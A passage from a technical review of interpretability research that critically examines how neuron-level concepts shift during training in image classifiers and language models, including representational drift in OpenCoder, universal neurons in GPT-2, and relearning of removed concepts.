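| VGG16 | 50% to 75% | 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.76 × 10⁻⁴ | −39% |
| ConvNeXt | 25% to 50% | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.48 × 10⁻⁴ | −1% |
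| ConvNeXt | 50% to 75% | 1.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.27 × 10⁻⁴ | −5% |

Park and colleagues conclude that concepts evolve more slowly in overfitted networks, but only the later VGG16 stage shows a large difference. The two ConvNeXt differences are so small that training from another random start might reverse them, and the researchers don't report how much results vary between repeated runs.

"Slowly" is also misleading, because the paper measured movement per gain in accuracy, not per epoch. The healthy VGG16 went from 50% to 75% accuracy between epochs 21 and 207, so its average neuron moved about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per epoch. The overfitted one reached 99% by epoch 30, so it must have covered the same stage in fewer than 30 epochs. Its average neuron therefore moved at least 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ per epoch, over three times as fast. The overfitted network needed less change in its concepts to gain the same accuracy,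 which would make sense if it was memorising images. An engineer watching the map epoch by epoch would see faster movement in the overfitted network, the opposite of the warning sign the paper describes.

Other studies also found that removing dropout changes what neurons respond to, though not in every architecture. Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors without dropout, but its accuracy fell only from about 50.0% to 49.2%. In Dreyer and colleagues' VGG-13, clarity was 41.8% without dropout and 47.1% with it, but in their two ResNets it differed by no more than one percentage point. The usual comparison of training and test accuracy is still a much simpler way to detect overfitting.

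### Pruning and adversarial training

Khan and colleagues also used Concept-Monitor to investigate why some less common training methods work. One was pruning, which removes weights from a network to make it smaller. They followed a procedure based on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network already contains a small one that can be trained to do as well. In each round, they trained ResNet-18 for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, then removed 40% of the remaining weights and reset the rest to their random starting values. Eight rounds leave $0.6^8$, or about 1.7%, of the weights. Accuracy fell only from 94.32% to 91.18%.

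Khan and colleagues labelled the neurons after each reset, before any further training. The number of interpretable neurons in the last group of layers increased from round to round, even though every remaining weight had its original random value. Some neurons without a clear concept after the first round had one by the fourth, usually a simple one such as a colour. Only the removal of weights could have caused this, so they suggest that the choice of which weights to remove stores part of what the network learned.

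That is plausible, but removing weights at random might also produce colour detectors. A neuron with fewer inputs may depend more on each one, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that neurons in an untrained ResNet-50 already responded strongly to colour. Repeating the experiment with the same number of weights removed at random would show how much the choice of weights matters.

The second case was adversarial training. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing an image so slightly that people barely notice. Adversarial training includes such altered images in the training, which makes the network more resistant but less accurate on ordinary images. Khan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it for 40 epochs:

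| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 94.29% | 83.42% |
| Accuracy on attacked images | about 0% | 50.00% |
| Neurons for colours | 2 | 30 |
| Neurons for dogs | 15 | 1 |
| Neurons for cars | 11 | 3 |
| Neurons for cats | 10 | 3 |

The neuron counts are for the last group of layers. Both networks had similar concepts at first but began to diverge after epoch 5. The standard network moved from colours to objects, including the classes it had to recognise, while the adversarially trained one kept relying on colours. Khan and colleagues argue that an attacker can easily disturb fine detail, so adversarial training pushes the network towards properties that are harder to disturb, such as colour. They saw the same pattern in several trained models.

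This is one of the better uses of a tracker, because accuracy figures alone don't show why the resistant network does worse on ordinary images. But the evidence is only a correlation. The missing dog and car detectors may have caused the drop in accuracy, or the network may have recognised dogs and cars through combinations of neurons that aren't individually labelled as dog or car detectors. Ablating the dog neurons in the standard network would show how much its accuracy depends on them.

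### Fine-tuning on new images

In fine-tuning, a network that has already learned one task continues training on another. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-34 to recognise diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. It reached 72.77% accuracy. At the start, its neurons responded to a wide range of objects. By epoch 29, fewer neurons had object or scene labels, and most of the interpretable ones had texture labels. This change makes sense because the disease shows up as dots and patches on the retina.

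Concept diversity fell during this successful run. The average distance between neurons on the map decreased slightly, from 0.735 to 0.726, and the anchor distance rose. Following Khan and colleagues' advice to treat falling diversity as a warning sign would have produced a false alarm here. A network that specialises in retinas doesn't need neurons that detect gardens or planes, so a useful set of anchors would have to depend on the task.

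The labels are also less reliable in this case, because Broden has no retinal photographs or medical terms. A neuron that had learned to detect a particular kind of lesion might get the label "dotted", just like a general detector of dots.

Zhou and colleagues tracked individual neurons while fine-tuning AlexNet from ImageNet to scenes and from scenes to ImageNet. Of the 256 neurons in conv5, 139 kept their concept in the first case and 135 in the second. So about half the neurons could be reused as they were, which may help explain why fine-tuning was much faster than training from scratch.

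Of the 117 neurons that changed concept on the way from ImageNet to scenes, 109 changed to something similar in some respect:

| What the old and new concepts shared | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| Nothing obvious | 8 |

Two dog detectors turned into detectors of horses and cows, which are common in the pastures and corrals of the new training set. Neuron 15 first detected white dogs. Its label then changed to "white" and "crystalline" before settling on "waterfall". The intermediate labels suggest that the neuron kept responding to white, textured areas while the objects containing them changed.

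Neuron 15 also passed through a colour and a texture as it changed from one concept to another, so Network Dissection can detect such transitions in conv5. Zhou and colleagues did not find any in the original run, which trained the network from scratch, and the Neuron 15 result makes it less likely that the method missed them. However, a neuron that starts with a strong preference is easier to follow than one that starts with random weights.

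### Training a network to have diverse concepts

If good networks have diverse concepts, it might help to reward diversity during training. Khan and colleagues tried this by adding the anchor distance to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{std}} + \beta\, d_{\text{anchor}},$$

with $\beta = 1$. A term like this, which steers training towards solutions with some desired property, is called a regulariser.

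Training requires calculating how a small change in any weight would affect the loss. IoU doesn't allow this calculation, because it depends on whether each pixel is above or below a threshold. Khan and colleagues instead used CLIP-Dissect with the cosine cubed measure, which varies smoothly with the neuron's activations. Running all of Broden through the network at every step would have been too slow, so they used the current batch of training images as the probing dataset. This makes the neurons' positions noisier, since most concepts will be rare or absent in any one batch.

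Each anchor affects only the neuron nearest to it. The regulariser pulls that neuron towards the anchor with the same strength however far away it is, because the gradient of a distance always has length 1. Training moves the neuron by changing the neuron's weights so that its activations across the batch become more similar to CLIP's scores for the anchor word. A neuron that is the nearest one to several anchors is pulled towards all of them, and a neuron that isn't the nearest to any anchor isn't pulled.

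| Network | Accuracy | Interpretable neurons | Anchor distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 47.48 ± 0.13% | 106 ± 4 | 0.39 ± 0.007 |
| ResNet-18, regularised | 48.33 ± 0.08% | 148 ± 7 | 0.36 ± 0.004 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 49.12 ± 0.44% | 544 ± 41 | 0.31 ± 0.003 |
| ResNet-50, regularised | 49.32 ± 0.02% | 361 ± 16 | 0.27 ± 0.006 |

With the regulariser, every measure improved on ResNet-18, and accuracy rose by 0.85 percentage points, well outside the variation between runs. On ResNet-50, accuracy rose by only 0.20 points, less than half the variation between runs of the standard network. The anchor distance improved, but the number of interpretable neurons fell by a third. Khan and colleagues present the regulariser as a way to increase both accuracy and interpretability, but only the ResNet-18 results support that.

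The two measures can diverge because the anchor distance also counts neurons below the cut-off for interpretability. The regulariser may have pulled some neurons between several anchors, leaving them without a convincing label. The number of interpretable neurons is also a doubtful sign of a good network. Among 835 image classifiers that Zimmermann and colleagues compared, the more accurate ones tended to have neurons that were less interpretable.

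Diversity may not be the reason for the gain on ResNet-18 either. The regulariser gives the network information from CLIP about what each training photograph shows, and CLIP was trained on far more images than the 365,000 in this experiment. Training a small network to imitate a stronger one often improves it. A fair control would train the same neurons to match CLIP's scores for a few randomly chosen words, without rewarding diversity. If accuracy rose just as much, the information from CLIP would explain the gain.

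### Whether trackers help with debugging

The researchers deliberately caused every fault in these studies, by setting the learning rate too high or removing the protection against overfitting, then checked the maps for changes. In every case, ordinary accuracy curves would have revealed the fault: accuracy of 3%, accuracy falling towards zero, or a gap of 62 percentage points between training and test images. The maps added a description of the damage, such as a layer full of background detectors. That might help an engineer who doesn't know the cause, but an overly high learning rate is among the first things most engineers would check.

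Trackers could be more useful for faults that leave accuracy intact, such as when a network relies on a clue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training images. Park and colleagues, for example, found that a network was using people to recognise bow ties. Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to examine a skin lesion classifier after 300 epochs of training and found that it was sensitive to plasters, rulers and reddened skin. Retraining strongly reduced the sensitivity to all three, but removing the neurons responsible did not. A tracker might have shown the plaster neurons much earlier, when starting again would have meant losing less training.

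The people who found these faults had built the tools. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether other people could find such faults using explanations of finished networks. They trained classifiers to depend on a misleading signal, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network depended on the signal, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

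In the user study, 200 participants judged whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and only some knew which misleading signals to look for. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the network's predictions. None of the explanations helped participants detect the fault if they did not already know the signal. Among those who did, only TCAV helped, and only for signals that people could see. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies.

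TCAV also inspired the score that Park and colleagues use to rank concept changes, but the result doesn't transfer directly to trackers. A TCAV user has to think of the hospital tag before testing for it. ConceptEvo can show image patches of the tag even if the user hasn't thought of it, but the user still has to notice them among the patches for thousands of neurons. Concept-Monitor is more limited, because it could identify the tag only if "hospital tag" were on its word list.

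No published study appears to have tested whether a neuron tracker helps engineers find unknown faults sooner. The closest user studies examined other questions. *NeuroViz* (2026) compares a new display of the training process with six existing tools on usability, mental workload and trust. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), graduate students marked misleading concepts in six sessions, using networks designed to base their predictions on a visible list of concepts. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 people were asked to identify defective models from attributions, which highlight the parts of an image that affected a prediction.

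Adebayo and colleagues' method would be a good starting point for the missing test. Researchers could plant a signal, save checkpoints, and find when the fault arose by measuring how many images switch class at each checkpoint when the signal is added. They could then give one group of engineers the loss and accuracy curves, give another group the same curves plus a tracker, and compare how soon each group stopped the faulty runs. The test would also need healthy runs, including some whose diversity falls for good reasons, as in the retinopathy network, to show how often the tracker leads engineers to stop training that was going well.

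## Whether a concept stays with the same neurons in a language model

The image trackers start with a neuron and look for its concept. Research on language models often starts with a concept instead, because monitoring or removing a concept requires knowing which neurons carry it. A list of those neurons stays useful during training only if the concept stays with them. In OpenCoder-1.5B, the code model that Wilam studied, the neurons carrying a concept kept changing long after the relevant predictions had stopped improving. Some other studies found much more stable neurons, partly because they tracked different things.

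### Finding the neurons for a Python loop

Wilam's method, the calibrated concept profile, finds the neurons that respond to a named piece of Python grammar, such as the "for" loop. The word "for" isn't enough to identify a loop. It starts one in `for x in range(3):`, but in the comment `# wait for input` it is an ordinary English word. A neuron that is equally active in both places responds to the word, not to the loop. The method therefore uses three sets of prompts:

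- Set A contains "for" loops.
- Set B contains the same word in other roles, such as in a comment, a string or a variable name.
- Set C is ordinary Python code, generated without regard to loops.

Set C supplies each neuron's usual average and spread, which the method uses to standardise activations. If $z_n(p)$ is neuron $n$'s standardised activation at the word "for" in prompt $p$, the neuron's entry in the profile is

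$$\pi_n = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p\in A} z_n(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p\in B} z_n(p).$$

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 3.0 on ordinary code, with a spread of 0.25. If it averages 3.75 on loops and 3.25 on other uses of "for" (set B), the standardised averages are 3 and 1, and the neuron's entry is the difference, 2. Averaging over many loops cancels out the quirks of single prompts, and subtracting the set B average removes the response to the word itself.

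A neuron may behave differently at a keyword than at a variable name, or late in a prompt than early. Wilam therefore measures the usual average and spread separately for 20 kinds of position, one for each combination of four classes of token and five stretches of the prompt. A token is a word or piece of text that the model handles as one unit.

A program writes 720 prompts for set A by placing each of eight basic loop shapes in 90 different contexts, and it writes another 720 for set B. It chooses names, nesting and nearby statements at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files. Real code would be more natural, but a researcher could not say exactly what it contained or produce a second sample of the same kind.

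The carrier set is the 5% of neurons with the highest entries, or 7,373 of OpenCoder's 147,456. Two sets of this size would share about 5% of their members by chance. The carriers of the "for" loop occur in all 24 layers. About a quarter of them also carry the "for" of a list comprehension, a one-line way of building a list. This overlap is far larger than chance would produce, but much smaller than it would be if the neurons responded only to the word.

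### Noise and false profiles

Wilam generates the whole collection twice, with the same eight shapes but new names and surroundings, to obtain a noise floor. At the last pretraining checkpoint, the carrier sets for the "for" loop from the two versions overlapped by 0.872.

For whole profiles, the noise unit is the distance between the two versions,

$$d = \sqrt{2(1-\cos)},$$

where $\cos$ is their cosine similarity. For the "for" loop it was 0.984, so $d$ is about 0.18. Early in the record, profiles from checkpoints only 1,000 training steps apart differed by a median of 8.56 noise units.

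Two further checks test whether the method finds a profile where none exists. One shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and the other splits a single set in half and subtracts one half from the other. Both should leave only noise. Wilam ran both checks on 31 pieces of grammar and compared each real profile with the 95th percentile of the false ones. The real profile was typically 10.7 times as large as that percentile for shuffled labels and 12.8 times for split sets, and never less than about 6 times.

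In an untrained network, the two carrier sets overlapped by 0.28, compared with about 0.84 in trained checkpoints. An overlap of 0.28 is still well above the 0.05 expected by chance, so the prompts and the network's design produce some pattern before any learning.

These checks show that the difference between sets A and B is real, but it may not come from the loop alone. Loops tend to appear with certain other statements, and the program did not match those statements in set B as closely as intended. When Wilam corrected for this afterwards, the profile of "for" moved by 2.95 noise units and that of "with", another Python statement, by 5.50.

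The profile also depends on the mixture of prompts. Changing the proportions of the surrounding factors moved it by a median of 2.34 noise units, and only 4 of 188 pieces of grammar had a profile that moved by less than one unit. Measuring the neurons' usual behaviour over broader kinds of position also changed which neurons counted as carriers, and the median overlap between the old and new sets was 0.73 to 0.87. "The neurons for the loop" therefore means the neurons that respond most to loops in this mixture of code, given this definition of usual behaviour.

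Tracking is less sensitive to these choices because the prompts are the same at every checkpoint. Correcting for the companion statements changed the overlap between checkpoints by at most 0.008 for the words "for" and "with", although it changed the profiles themselves much more.

### Predictions settle while the neurons change

Wilam applied the method to 169 constructs, which are pieces of Python grammar or built-in names such as "len". The main training phase had a constant learning rate, and its 35 checkpoints ran from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens. The first 20 were 1,000 steps apart, and the gaps then widened. Wilam had predicted in writing that most constructs would settle on fixed carriers during this phase, but none did.

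The loss measurements cover only the 16 constructs that have positions where the grammar restricts what can come next. For instance, a colon has to follow `for x in y`. Of 24 loss curves at such positions, 20 were flat from 84 billion tokens (about 4% of training) to the end of training, four rose, and none fell.

At some of these positions, the model had little left to learn. After `for x`, its loss was between 0.55 and 0.59 nats, close to the 0.571 nats of unavoidable uncertainty in the prompts. An increase in loss of 1 nat means that the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 2.7. But the model's loss on later uses of a loop's variable was still about 2.5 nats, well above what a perfect predictor would achieve.

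To find out whether the carriers mattered, Wilam set their activations to zero and compared the damage with that from removing random sets of the same size:

| Tokens seen | Median extra loss from removing the current carriers | 95% interval | Constructs with more damage than the random average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 nats | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 nats | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 |
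| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 nats | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 |

An extra 0.40 nats cuts the typical probability of the right token by a third. The effect varies widely between constructs. For "try", which begins a block of code that might fail, the extra loss was 5.95 nats. Wilam concludes that the model came to depend more on its carriers throughout training. The medians are consistent with this, but the intervals for the last two checkpoints overlap almost completely. Individually, 2 constructs at the first checkpoint and 8 at each later one did more damage than any of the 320 random sets. The evidence is therefore stronger for the early growth in dependence than for the later growth.

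Random sets of neurons are also a weak baseline. The neurons that carry "for" tend to carry many other constructs too, so removing them may do general damage. Comparing this with the effect of removing neurons that carry another construct would show how much of the damage is specific to loops.

Meanwhile, the neurons carrying a concept kept changing. Near the start of the record, turnover over 1,000 steps was 0.54 above the level expected from noise alone. By 84 billion tokens, this excess had fallen to 0.19. Over the rest of training, the excess for checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart fell from 0.40 to 0.30. Noise added another 0.16, so at the end of training nearly half of the neurons in a set still looked different after a gap of that length.

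Only 14% of the carriers found at 84 billion tokens were still in the final sets. Removing these old carriers at the end of training did a median of 0.14 nats more damage than removing random neurons, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42, so Wilam could not distinguish them from random sets. That doesn't prove they had lost their function, and for 4 of the 14 constructs tested, removing the old set did more damage than removing any of the random sets. But removing the old carriers clearly did less damage than removing the final ones, by a median of 0.28 nats.

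Neuroscientists have observed something similar in animals, which they call representational drift. Over days or weeks, different neurons come to carry the same information while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Wilam borrows the term. The information in the code model also stayed easy to read. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, distinguished loops from other uses of "for", and made equivalent distinctions for other constructs, with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at the three trained checkpoints tested. A new probe is trained for each checkpoint and can use whichever neurons carry the information at that point, so its accuracy doesn't show whether drift has occurred.

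### Whether the study could have missed settling

Wilam's original rule counted a construct as settled once at least 70% of the neurons carrying it still did so at a later checkpoint and the share stayed above that level. By this rule, 12 constructs appeared to settle at 1.527 trillion tokens, but this was an effect of checkpoint spacing. Near the end of training, the only later checkpoints available were closer to the checkpoint being tested, so fewer neurons had had time to stop carrying the construct. Wilam then required agreement between different spacings and at least two later checkpoints, and none of the 12 settling dates remained.

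Changing a rule after seeing the results can make it too strict to detect anything, so Wilam tested the new rule by adding artificial settling to the real turnover curves. The rule detected over 99% of abrupt settlings at each of five points in training between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and made no false detections in 338 attempts. It also detected over 99% of gradual settlings that began by 500 billion tokens, but none that began at 1 or 1.5 trillion.

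The set of neurons carrying a concept may have been stabilizing gradually over the last three quarters of training. It did not stabilize suddenly or begin to stabilize early. Turnover was still falling when training ended, so a longer run might eventually have produced stable sets.

Developers also commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which might make a finished model's neurons steadier. OpenCoder's released checkpoints include a short branch with a lowered learning rate, and carrier turnover slowed there for all 169 constructs. However, the mixture of training data changed at the same time, so the slowdown may have had a different cause.

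### Neurons that leave and return

Wilam counted about 18 million cases in which a neuron left a construct's carrier set between neighbouring checkpoints. The neuron later rejoined the set in 57% of these cases, compared with 17% for other neurons outside the set at the same time. The median absence was 10,000 steps.

Noise could push some neurons near the 5% boundary out of the set and back in. Wilam argues that this explains little, because in 92.5% of departures the neuron's entry fell by more than its own noise, and these neurons returned just as often. But a neuron can fall that far and still be close to the boundary. About a third of departing neurons were still in the top 10%, whereas most neurons outside the set are much further from the boundary. A fairer test would compare the departed neurons with others that responded equally strongly at the same point in training.

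For 167 of the 169 constructs, the carrier set at every checkpoint most resembled the one immediately before or after it, so the sets as a whole did not return to an earlier state. In Wilam's account, a large, lasting pool of neurons can carry a construct, and the selection that does so keeps changing during training.

That fits the idea that many sets of neurons can perform the same function. Suppose two neurons respond to loops with strengths 2 and 0, and the next layer adds their responses. If the strengths drift to 1 and 1, and then to 0 and 2, the sum stays 2 and the network's output doesn't change, even though a different neuron now responds to loops. Superposition, the spreading of features over several neurons, could give a network many such alternatives.

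Random variation between training batches could move the weights among these alternatives. Theorists have shown that such noise causes drift in a simple two-layer network, and that the drift should be steady at a constant learning rate and slower for common inputs. In OpenCoder, however, the drift kept slowing, and the neurons carrying common constructs changed about as fast as those carrying rare ones.

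The weights also moved less than noise alone would suggest. If each step moved a weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ in a random direction, then after $D$ steps it would have moved about

$$\eta\sqrt{D}.$$

With $\eta = 0.0003$ and 25,000 steps, the predicted distance is about 0.047. In the one layer that Wilam measured, weights moved about 65% of the predicted distance over periods of this length early in training, but only 30% late in training. Their steps increasingly cancelled out, as if the weights were confined to a shrinking region.

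Wilam considers this confined movement among equivalent sets the best explanation. Nothing in the record contradicts it, but it is flexible enough to fit faster or slower drift as well, and Wilam worked it out after seeing the data. Three other explanations have less support:

- New learning might push old constructs off their neurons. Carrier sets did change slightly more when other sets were growing, but the correlation was only 0.09, and neurons that belonged to many sets changed least.
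- A neuron's response might widen to related constructs while its original response weakens. An early analysis seemed to show this, but the effect disappeared once Wilam accounted for words that the prompts had in common.
- Weight decay might move the weights even when the loss is flat. The weights grew overall, so it was probably not the main cause, but OpenCoder's developers did not publish the setting.

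Wilam proposes training the same model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, which would separate the effect of the learning rate from that of new data. The existing evidence comes from one model, one training run and artificial Python prompts. The first checkpoint also comes too late to show how the carrier sets formed, because by then 167 of the 169 constructs already had at least half of their profile's squared size in 5% of the neurons.

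### Neurons with counterparts in other runs

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compares five versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, trained from different random starts, to find neurons that appear regardless of the start. Across 100 million tokens, between 1% and 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other versions that were active on the same inputs. Most of these universal neurons had a clear interpretation.

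Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed such neurons through the training of five small GPT-2 models, using checkpoints at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps. For each neuron $k$ in one model, they calculated

$$\varrho_k = \max_\ell \rho_{k,\ell} - \max_\ell \bar\rho_{k,\ell}.$$

The first term is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron $\ell$ in another model. The second is the highest correlation after a random rotation that mixes the other model's neurons. Subtracting the second term removes the similarity that would remain even if individual neurons had no special role. A neuron with a highest correlation of 0.8 before the rotation and 0.2 after it would score 0.6, above the cut-off of 0.5 for a universal neuron.

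The share of universal neurons grew from 4.7% to 5.7% between the first and last checkpoints. Over 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and over 90% in the last two layers. This seems to contradict Wilam's results, in which only about half of OpenCoder's carriers were still carriers at the next checkpoint late in training.

However, a universal neuron only has to match some neuron in another model at each checkpoint. It could match a neuron that responds to commas at 100,000 steps and one that responds to years at 200,000 steps, and still count as persistent. This may be rare. Researchers could check by correlating each neuron's activations with its own earlier activations on the same text.

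The choice to study universal neurons matters more. These are the few neurons that recur across training runs, so they are probably unusually stable. The result would be the same even if the other 94% changed constantly.

Nandan and colleagues also report that removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the others had very little effect. The second result is hard to accept as stated, because it would mean removing about 94% of the MLP neurons. Comparing groups of equal size would be more informative.

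### Neurons chosen for their effect on the output

Two other studies selected neurons by their effect on the model's predictions rather than by their response to a concept, but they reached nearly opposite conclusions about stability.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, studied OLMo-7B with 906 prompts about simple relations, such as countries and their capitals. They scored each neuron by how much its output $v$ raised the probability of the correct token $w$:

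$$I(v) = \log p(w\mid x+v) - \log p(w\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the information passing through the network at that point. They then compared the top 1% of MLP neurons at neighbouring checkpoints. The overlap reached 10.2% at about 70,000 steps and fell to 4.9% by 600,000.

These percentages look worse than they are, because Wang and colleagues divided the number of shared neurons by the number in either set. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of $J$ by this measure means that a share

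$$s = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

of the neurons stayed. An overlap of 4.9% therefore means that 9% stayed, which is still very few. The decline may also be partly an effect of spacing, the problem that misled Wilam's first rule, because the later checkpoints appear to be further apart. Wang and colleagues give no noise floor either, so some of the turnover might appear at a single checkpoint with a different set of facts.

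They also studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model whose layers each have 64 small networks, called experts, and send each token to only eight of them. Its overlap reached 44.2%, meaning 61% of the neurons stayed. The restriction to eight experts wouldn't produce this much overlap by chance. Even if the same eighth of the neurons handled every prompt, two random selections of the same size from that eighth would have only about 8% in common.

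Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design. But OLMoE also had half as many layers as OpenCoder, twice as much training, and more code and mathematics in its data, any of which might have contributed. Whatever the cause, the difference is a reason not to assume that every language model drifts as much as OpenCoder.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a much steadier group of neurons. They studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". Pythia-1B, the larger of their two models, got 99% of test pairs right after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and 95% at the end.

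They measured the model's preference for the correct verb by the agreement gap $G$, the logarithm of how many times more probable it was than the wrong one. They then ranked the neurons at the subject, here "key", and changed the activations of the highest-ranked ones in two ways:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{average}}}{G_{\text{base}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{other}}}.$$

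For $G_{\text{average}}$, Yao and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with their averages over many sentences. For $G_{\text{swapped}}$, they used the activations from the matching sentence with "keys". The gap for that sentence is $G_{\text{other}}$. Suppose the gap is 3.5 for "key" and −3.5 for "keys". If the swap lowers the first gap to 0, the neurons are 50% sufficient, since they account for half of the difference between the sentences. Yao and colleagues followed the smallest group of neurons that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient.

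In Pythia-1B, this group shrank from an estimated 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and ended at 31. The final group still included 18 of those 21 neurons. Most of the ten separate runs of the smaller Pythia model also kept a stable core.

The attention heads that used this information were less stable. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, in this case from the subject to the verb. Early in Pythia-1B's training, a head in the last layer had the largest effect, but by step 18,000 a head two layers earlier had a larger effect. The neurons that had fed the first head increasingly fed the second. So even when a concept stays with the same neurons, the rest of the network may use those neurons differently.

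Part of the contrast with Wilam's study comes from how stability is measured. Yao and colleagues report that 40 of the 42 neurons in the group at step 8,000 had already been in it at step 5,000. Wilam's measure is the share of the earlier group that left, which here is 43 of 83 neurons, or 52%. The two measures differ less after step 18,000, and the group was stable by both until step 50,000.

Converting each result to the share of an earlier set that remained late in training makes them easier to compare:

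| Model | How the neurons were chosen | Size of the earlier set | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder-1.5B | Response to a Python construct | 7,373 | 49% |
| GPT-2 Small | Match with a neuron in another run | About 2,000 | Over 80% |
| OLMo-7B | Effect on 906 facts | About 3,500 | 9% |
| OLMoE | Effect on 906 facts | About 10,500 | 61% |
| Pythia-1B | Effect on verb agreement | 41 | 71% |

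The gaps between checkpoints differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But choosing neurons by their effect can't by itself explain the stability in Pythia, because the neurons in OLMo-7B were chosen that way too. The number of neurons may matter more, since a few dozen neurons that account for most of the effect could stay the same while thousands of weaker ones change. Wilam tried narrower selections and found about the same rate of change, but even the smallest typically had 744 neurons, far more than the group in Pythia.

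The subject matter could also cause the disagreement. Verb agreement is a single choice that comes up constantly in English, while the 906 prompts combine facts, word associations and stereotypes. Researchers could test these explanations by applying Yao and colleagues' method to single Python constructs in OpenCoder. If it found a few dozen stable neurons, the size of the set would explain most of the disagreement.

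Even a small, stable group of neurons can disappear suddenly. The loss spiked late in training in two of the ten runs of the smaller Pythia model. Between steps 50,000 and 143,000, one of these runs kept none of its 12 agreement neurons, and the other kept one of 35. The model in the first run got no worse at choosing the right verb, so the verb test alone would not have revealed that it was relying on different neurons.

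### Concepts that return after removal

A more drastic test of whether a concept depends on particular neurons is to remove them and continue training. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small language models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They then removed the half of each model's neurons that best distinguished place names from other words, and trained the model again.

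In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034. This score combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and 1 is perfect. Two more epochs of training brought it back to 0.915. The neurons that responded most to place names had been most common in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier.

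One neuron had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After retraining, it also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus", and by the end "Bronze" was again among its top words. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were able to take over place names because they already responded to something similar. This is plausible for DistilBERT, where the neurons that responded most to place names after retraining tended to have had similar concepts before. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, most neurons kept similar concepts whether or not they took on place names, so there is little evidence that the ones that did were better suited to it.

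The control experiment also raises doubts about the selection of neurons. In DistilGPT2, removing the place-name neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, but removing random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. If the selected neurons had been essential for finding names, removing them should have lowered the score more than removing random ones. Removing half of a network also disrupts too much to show that the damage was specific to one concept.

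The recovery still shows that these models could quickly learn to do the task with other neurons, as Wilam's favoured explanation requires. But they did so after severe damage and under strong pressure to recover, whereas OpenCoder's carriers changed without comparable damage and while the loss was flat. The two kinds of change may therefore have different causes.

### What a list from one checkpoint can support

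A list of neurons that respond to a concept describes one checkpoint on one set of prompts. Researchers can check whether the response is stronger than chance would explain by using a second set of prompts to measure noise and comparing the listed neurons with random ones. Removing the listed neurons from the same checkpoint can then show whether its predictions depend on them. These tests are enough for many questions about a finished model, because its weights no longer change.

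The same list may be a poor guide to a later checkpoint. If a monitor tracked the neurons that were OpenCoder's carriers at 84 billion tokens, only 14% of them would still be carriers by the end of training. The developers could avoid this by making a new list at regular intervals, but they would have to measure the turnover to find out how often, because it depends on the model and the concept. A small group of neurons chosen for their effect might last much longer, as in Pythia, but the developers would need to check it again after any spike in the loss.

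Removing the neurons identified with a concept does not reliably remove the concept if training will continue. Anyone who tries this should retest the model's behaviour after further training and look for the concept in the whole network, not just in the neurons that used to carry it.

Drift also makes it harder to interpret the changes that concept trackers show. When an image classifier's neuron switches from "dog" to "striped", the network may have learned something new, or another neuron may have taken over detecting dogs. Readers can't tell which happened from a plot of one neuron. A tracker could also show how many neurons in the layer respond to dogs and how much accuracy the network loses without them. If both stay constant while the individual neurons change, the network probably hasn't lost the concept.

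A concept may last as a pattern spread over many neurons. Studies that use crosscoders to track learned features report that the features consolidate during training, which could happen even if the neurons that carry them keep changing.

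## What happens when a neuron responds to several concepts

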